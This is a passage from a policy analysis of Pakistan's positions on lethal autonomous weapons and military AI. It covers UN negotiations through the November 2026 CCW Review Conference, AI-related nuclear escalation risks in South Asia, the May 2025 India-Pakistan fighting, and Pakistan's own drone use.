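The chair's drafts were closer in substance to Pakistan's proposals, although last-minute bargaining may have changed some of the wording. Like Pakistan's 2023 paper, the rolling text had two tiers and covered human responsibility and accountability.

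Its definition was also broadly compatible with Pakistan's. In March, in den Bosch described a LAWS as a weapon system that can identify, select and engage targets. He told that month's GGE session that he had put "identify" back because some delegations regarded identifying and selecting a target as distinct steps (United Nations, 2026). The radar-seeking munition would probably count as a LAWS under both this description and the definition that Haq attributes to Pakistan's 2024 paper.

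The difference over human control matters more. In the November 2025 paper, 42 members, including Pakistan, saw growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", whereas Pakistan's own text requires "human control over the decision to use force". If the right amount of control depends on the context, limits set before launch might be enough over the open sea but not near a town. By joining the paper, Pakistan accepted wording that does not clearly require a person to approve each strike. This supports the looser reading of its 2023 proposal, although governments often sign joint papers with wording they would not have chosen.

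Pakistan also accepted the rolling text as a basis for negotiations, though it was weaker than Pakistan's 2023 proposal in one respect. The proposal implies a prohibition on systems that target people, and Stop Killer Robots complained in September 2025 that the rolling text did not include one.

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the September agreement. Neither country blocked the report, though either could have. Because it left the legal form open, they could accept it while still opposing a treaty.

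### The Seventh Review Conference

That disagreement became acute at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026 and ended a day late, on Saturday 21 November. Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. In a video message, he urged delegates from more than 120 states to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

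Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. All seven had joined Pakistan in the November 2025 paper, but Pakistan did not sponsor their proposal. The other 34 members behind that paper did not sponsor it either, so Pakistan's absence does not show that it had changed its mind.

The proposal failed, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia had weakened the result and left open whether any future measures would be binding. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, also names Israel as an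 opponent and counts over 100 countries in favour of a binding agreement. Mills writes for a small news site, but the claim about Israel is credible because Israel voted against Resolution 80/57 a year earlier.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group for international law, said states were putting off the problem for two more years. Nakamitsu's view has some merit, because elaborating an accord sounds closer to drafting one than the GGE's old task of formulating elements. But states that oppose a treaty have given up nothing, because they can still object to a binding text in 2028.

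The Associated Press account of the conference does not mention Pakistan. The best guide to Pakistan's position is the November 2025 paper, which puts it among the states that wanted to begin negotiations in the CCW. Pakistan got the forum it wanted but not the negotiations. Any one country could have prevented the agreement by objecting, so Pakistan evidently chose not to hold out for more.

### Which forum should negotiate the treaty?

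If a few countries keep blocking a CCW protocol, supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Before the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to seek a mandate for a protocol and to take another procedural route if they could not reach consensus. After the New York consultations, the campaign had also called for further meetings under the General Assembly.

A majority of the UN General Assembly could vote to convene a negotiating conference open to all 193 members, and the conference could adopt a treaty by vote. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013 after attempts at consensus had failed. Cuba still objects to that treaty and told the First Committee in 2023 that the vote had been premature. The Assembly also convened the conference that produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which had 74 parties by October 2025, none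 of them nuclear-armed.

A process outside the UN needs no mandate from the Assembly. A willing government invites others to negotiate, and the participants set their own rules. Canada led such talks on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, and Norway did the same for cluster munitions a decade later. Governments that dislike the idea can stay away, which makes it easier to agree on strict rules but leaves some of the biggest military powers not bound by them.

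Pakistan has opposed arms treaties made outside the UN framework, including the Convention on Cluster Munitions. On 1 November 2023, the day it voted for the first LAWS resolution, it abstained on the First Committee's resolutions supporting the cluster munitions and landmine treaties. Egypt also abstained on both and complained that states had concluded the treaties outside the UN.

Military interests may matter to Pakistan as much as this principle. India defended its own abstention on landmines by citing the needs of states with long borders, and it shares one of its long borders with Pakistan.

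Taken literally, Pakistan's objection would apply to a LAWS treaty negotiated outside the UN, as the cluster munitions convention was, but not to one negotiated under the General Assembly. But Pakistan does not welcome every treaty made within the UN. It has not joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and in 2025 it was among the countries that asked for a vote on all or part of the resolution supporting that treaty.

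Pakistan also has practical reasons to prefer the CCW. India, Russia and the United States all take part in the GGE, so a protocol negotiated there would be more likely to include them, although CCW members can decline to join individual protocols. A treaty without India would do little for Pakistan's security. The consensus rule has frustrated Pakistan on LAWS, but Pakistan has for years relied on the same rule in the Conference on Disarmament to block negotiations on a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. It would therefore be awkward for Pakistan to argue that states should abandon consensus whenever a few of them object.

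Pakistan voted for the New York consultations in 2024, so it seems willing to accept General Assembly discussions that support the CCW. Deciding whether to back New York negotiations that replaced the CCW talks would be harder. Pakistan might have to decide before 2028, because the Assembly can vote to open negotiations at any of its annual sessions.

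## What does Pakistan want for military AI in South Asia, and does its own conduct fit?

Pakistan wants rules on military AI that go well beyond LAWS, because it fears that AI could push a crisis with India towards nuclear war. It made this case most fully in its 2025 submission under General Assembly Resolution 79/239, which deals with military AI in general.

### How AI could turn a crisis nuclear

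Pakistan holds that nuclear deterrence relies on human rationality, perception and political decision-making. Leaders hold back because they understand what retaliation would mean, and Pakistan sees several ways AI could weaken that restraint.

A government that uses AI to analyse satellite images and intercepted signals may come to believe that it knows where its rival keeps its nuclear weapons. It may then consider a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy those weapons before the rival can launch them. Pakistan warns that such a belief could be a "false sense of confidence". The rival could still retaliate with a few launchers that the software missed.

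AI also speeds up fighting, which leaves leaders less time to check a warning, contact the other side or accept a mediator. Commanders under that pressure may trust a software recommendation even when it is flawed. Pakistan adds that an early-warning system could start a conflict if it malfunctions or an enemy feeds it false data.

Automated conventional forces could then draw in nuclear ones. If both armies automate their responses, neither may be able to control how large the fighting grows or how long it lasts. Conventional and nuclear forces can share bases and communications, and some missiles can carry either kind of warhead. A defender cannot tell which kind an incoming missile of this type carries. In October 2025, Pakistan asked the First Committee how an AI-driven command system would react to such a missile.

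This is a reasonable account of what could go wrong, but Pakistan cites no crisis in which AI caused an escalation of this kind. Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat, analysts at the Indian think tank ORF, argue in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) that AI could also reduce false alarms by processing information better, and might prevent accidental launches.

Pakistan's emphasis on false confidence also leaves out surveillance that really could find its launchers, which would threaten its deterrent more than surveillance that only seemed to. Pakistan therefore has a reason to want limits on India's AI, however reliable that AI becomes.

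### Three proposed measures

Pakistan suggested that states negotiate:

- a commitment to maintain human control, and not replace human judgement, in decisions to use nuclear weapons;
- a prohibition on using AI to manipulate data or to target nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, systems and links through which a state controls its nuclear weapons; and
- restraint in deploying and using AI capabilities that could set off pre-emptive strikes and add to the risk of nuclear escalation.

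Human control over nuclear use is the easiest of these to agree on. India also says that humans would make such decisions. But a commitment to human control over the final decision does little to ensure that the information behind it is reliable. A leader who orders a launch because of a false alarm produced by AI is still formally in control.

The prohibition on targeting NC3 has a different gap because it covers only attacks that use AI. An air force could bomb a nuclear command post without AI and still comply, and if it did use AI to find the post, nobody could tell from the ruins.

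Restraint on destabilising capabilities would do the most to address Pakistan's fear of a first strike, but Pakistan does not say which capabilities it means. Software that searches for missile launchers may also help an army find tanks or watch a border, so India would lose more than a way to attack nuclear forces if it gave that software up.

Pakistan returned to these ideas at the Security Council in late November 2026, days after the CCW Review Conference had failed to open treaty negotiations. Its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that nuclear decisions must remain under human control and that states must never use AI to target nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports that he also asked for restraint and confidence-building measures, but attributes the call for urgent negotiations on a LAWS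 treaty to Secretary-General Guterres.

### Which UN body would do what?

Pakistan does not want a single treaty or forum to cover all of military AI. It would divide the work among four bodies.

| UN body | Work Pakistan wants it to do |
| --- | --- |
| Conference on Disarmament (CD) | Negotiate measures on AI and nuclear risk in a dedicated subsidiary group |
| UN Disarmament Commission | Write guidelines on confidence-building measures, both global and regional |
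| First Committee | Debate regular reports from the Secretary-General and keep a catalogue of military AI capabilities, using information that states volunteer |
| CCW | Conclude a binding protocol on LAWS, covering the humanitarian, legal and ethical issues |

In 2023, Pakistan asked the Conference on Disarmament (CD) to add an agenda item on military AI, in paper CD/2397. Another paper, CD/2450, sets out Pakistan's views on the role of each forum, and Pakistan cited it to the First Committee in October 2025. The Disarmament Commission, which includes every UN member, can only deliberate and recommend, but Pakistan points out that the Commission produced guidelines on confidence-building in 1988. Pakistan would also consider a UN register of military AI applications, though for now it prefers to use existing bodies.

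This division would address a weakness in the CCW talks, which Pakistan says have given too little attention to security. But it assigns the most dangerous problem to a forum that has not completed a treaty since the 1990s. Pakistan likes the CD because its consensus rule protects every member's vital security interests. The same rule would let India veto any limit on Indian surveillance. Pakistan hopes that work on AI could revitalise the CD, but the members would bring the same rivalries to AI.

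Pakistan is less enthusiastic about voluntary initiatives outside the UN, such as the summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. It accepts that they can encourage dialogue and political will, but objects that they lack universal participation and could fragment the rules if states pursue them in isolation. In his *Statement by Permanent Representative of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva*, Bilal Ahmad (2025) told the First Committee of a related worry that developing countries might have no part in shaping the norms yet suffer the consequences of an unregulated race.

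### Votes on military AI

The General Assembly votes on military AI separately from LAWS. In 2024 the First Committee approved the text that became Resolution 79/239 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists North Korea and Russia as the two votes against, so Pakistan did not vote against it. Pakistan responded to the resolution with the submission described above.

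The Assembly adopted a follow-up in 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. It provided for a three-day meeting of states in 2026 to exchange views and consider next steps. The United States had supported the 2024 text but opposed this one, objecting that it might lead to a "global governance regime" for AI, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). Pakistan is not among the five countries that Klare lists as voting against it in the First Committee. Pakistan probably voted in favour, since it wants military AI to stay on the UN's agenda and the resolution keeps it there.

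India (2025) also voted for the follow-up in the First Committee. It abstained on two paragraphs because it regards armed conflict as a matter for international humanitarian law and does not accept that human rights law creates obligations there.

A separate 2025 resolution, 80/23, asked for national policies affirming that AI-enabled nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems will remain under human control and will not be able to initiate the use of nuclear weapons on their own. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Patil and Rawat's list of the nine opponents includes France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not Pakistan.

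Pakistan may have abstained, as India did in the First Committee. Pakistan explained its vote there. States often do this when they have reservations, but supporters of a resolution do it too. An abstention would be awkward for Pakistan because the resolution calls for much the same commitment on human control that Pakistan urges every nuclear-weapon state to make.

### Did India use autonomous weapons in May 2025?

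Pakistan says the dangers it describes have already appeared in South Asia. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025. The fighting lasted four days and killed around 70 people, according to Arab News' *UN disarmament panel passes Pakistan-led resolutions on arms control, nuclear security* (2025).

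Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, raised the conflict at the Security Council on 24 September 2025. Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025) reports him saying that one nuclear-armed state had used "autonomous munitions" and high-speed dual-capable cruise missiles against another, and that this showed the dangers of AI. That article and Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI* (2025) both report that he called for a ban on AI applications without "meaningful human control".

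Ahmad made the accusation explicit on 10 October, when he told the First Committee that India had used "autonomous loitering munitions". He called the attack the first use of such capabilities by one nuclear-armed state against another. Pakistan repeated the claim in the committee on 27 October without naming India.

Neither Asif nor Ahmad identified the munition. They probably meant the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, because Pakistan's military said on 8 May that it had shot down 25 of them. India said the same day that it had attacked air-defence radars in Pakistan, including at Lahore.

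The Harop, a successor to the radar-seeking Harpy, also carries a camera. An operator can watch the video, choose the target and call off the attack, and a Harop used this way is not a LAWS. The weapon can also home in on radar signals. If India released it to find any matching radar in an area, it would resemble the munition in the earlier illustration, which could be lawful under the looser reading of Pakistan's 2023 proposal. Asif and Ahmad gave no evidence that the munitions chose their own targets, so the claim that they were autonomous remains unproven.

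The missiles are a poor example of the dangers of AI. A dual-capable missile is dangerous because the defender cannot tell whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional, and that is true even if neither side uses AI.

India described its opening strikes as measured and non-escalatory, and said they had hit militant camps. Patil and Rawat nevertheless acknowledge that the crisis further strained nuclear deterrence. The ceasefire does not fit Pakistan's argument that machine-speed warfare leaves no room for diplomacy. Ahmad himself credits President Trump and several friendly countries with helping to arrange it, although India denies that outsiders mediated. The conflict is better evidence that governments will use unmanned weapons against a nuclear-armed neighbour than that AI removes their control over escalation.

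### Why does India resist?

India has regarded a binding LAWS treaty as premature and wanted to keep the subject in the CCW. When India (2025) explained its abstention on AI in nuclear command, it gave reasons that also bear on LAWS. It said that the issue needed further deliberation because states lacked a common understanding of some concepts, that AI could improve NC3, and that "a technology, as a whole, should not be stigmatized".

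The complaint about stigma is a weak objection to Pakistan's LAWS proposal, which would prohibit weapons with particular faults rather than AI as a whole. The complaint about unclear concepts is stronger, because Pakistan has not defined the human control its proposal requires.

India also has to think about China. Patil and Rawat write that India faces two nuclear-armed neighbours, must keep pace with its adversaries and cannot risk a rigid doctrine while other armies adopt AI. They see little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, and note that it has told the UN human judgement and oversight are essential in military AI. India can accept human oversight in principle and still refuse limits that would leave it weaker against China.

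Pakistan's regional proposals do not solve that problem. Ahmad offered India a Strategic Restraint Regime, an arrangement to avoid a regional arms race, and complained that the two countries had last held formal talks on nuclear and conventional confidence-building in 2012. Pakistan has also proposed a balance of conventional forces. India would be limiting forces that it also needs against China, while China would make no matching concession. A worldwide LAWS treaty that included China would meet this objection better than a bilateral one.

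### Pakistan's own drones and AI

Pakistan has built up its own unmanned forces. In September 2015 its military announced the first strike by the Burraq, a Pakistani-made armed drone, against militants in the country's north-west. Pakistan has since acquired armed drones from China and Turkey, including the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and Akinci, and developed more of its own. The air force set up a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020 for military and civilian research.

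Pakistan has also used loitering munitions abroad. In January 2024, two days after Iran struck targets in Pakistan, Pakistan's military said it had attacked militant hideouts inside Iran with drones, rockets and loitering munitions.

India and Pakistan both used drones in May 2025. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 of them against 36 locations in one night, and that the wreckage suggested the use of the Songar, a Turkish armed drone with a remote operator. Pakistan's military later said its drones had flown over Indian cities, including New Delhi.

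None of this shows that Pakistan has used LAWS. The Burraq and the Songar have human operators, and a loitering munition counts as a LAWS only if it selects its own target. Pakistan's conduct is therefore compatible with its call for a treaty on LAWS.

Pakistan's attack in Iran is harder to reconcile with the rest of Pakistan's case. Pakistan has argued since 2013 that governments fight more readily when they risk no soldiers of their own, and it objected to American drone strikes on its territory because they violated its sovereignty. In Iran, it used unmanned weapons across a border without Iran's consent. Pakistan can reply that Iran struck first, but that defends the attack rather than the general argument against such weapons.

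Pakistan's 2023 proposal does not cover buying or storing weapons, so both Pakistan and India could buy prohibited systems abroad and stockpile them. This gap matters more because Pakistan relies on foreign suppliers.

### Principle, rivalry or insurance?

Pakistan may simply believe that machines should not decide whom to kill. It has supported a ban or a binding treaty for thirteen years, through changes of government and diplomats, and a treaty would bind Pakistan as well as India. When it took up the cause in 2013, its diplomats talked far more about drones than about India's autonomous weapons. But principle does not explain why Pakistan abstains on the resolutions supporting the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, which also concern weapons that kill civilians indiscriminately. Pakistan also has not explained how the looser reading of its 2023 proposal fits its claim that LAWS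 are unethical by nature.

Rivalry with India explains more of the pattern. A poorer country has an interest in stopping an arms race that its richer neighbour is likely to win. Ahmad said that India's "perceived military and technological asymmetry" had emboldened it. He also rejected a treaty that would ban only the production of fissile material, because it would leave existing stocks untouched and preserve the advantage of countries with larger ones. Pakistan thus supports a limit that could stop India from pulling ahead but opposes one that could make its own disadvantage permanent. Ahmad accuses the major powers of backing only proposals that require no sacrifice from them, but Pakistan's own choices also follow its interests.

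This explanation also has a weakness, because autonomy does not always favour the richer side. Cheap autonomous munitions could let a smaller force threaten expensive aircraft and radars, and a ban would deprive Pakistan of that option. For the explanation to hold, Pakistan would have to believe that India could build more and better systems, or that the added risk of nuclear war outweighed any gain. Its statements suggest it believes both.

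A more suspicious interpretation is that Pakistan uses diplomacy to slow others down while it builds its own systems. A 2023 statement from Pakistan's UN mission in Geneva repeated the treaty proposal's warning that, without rules, states would have to defend themselves with what they had. Dunya News' *Pakistan urges UN to halt arms race, calls for Kashmir talks* (2026) reports that Pakistani envoy Tahir Hussain Andrabi told the General Assembly in October 2026 that his country did not want an arms race but would maintain whatever defences it needed. These statements keep the option of LAWS open but do not show that Pakistan is developing them. An AI research centre could just as well work on maintenance, logistics or surveillance.

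Pakistan also has a good reply to the charge of hypocrisy. A government can want a mutual ban and still arm until one exists, because giving up a weapon alone would leave it exposed to a rival that kept it. Many governments take this view of nuclear disarmament. Pakistan's conduct would be inconsistent only if it refused a ban that also bound India, or if it blocked the negotiations it asks for. No one has offered Pakistan such a ban, and it has joined other states in saying it is ready to negotiate.

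That reply works for Pakistan's security argument but much less well for its moral one. If it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide who dies, it is still wrong when an enemy does it first. The reply also fits poorly with Pakistan's demand in 2014 that countries developing LAWS stop at once, without waiting for a treaty. Pakistan could remove much of the doubt by pledging not to develop or use LAWS as long as India did the same. This pledge would leave Pakistan free to develop LAWS if India did, and it would not need the agreement of Russia or the United States.
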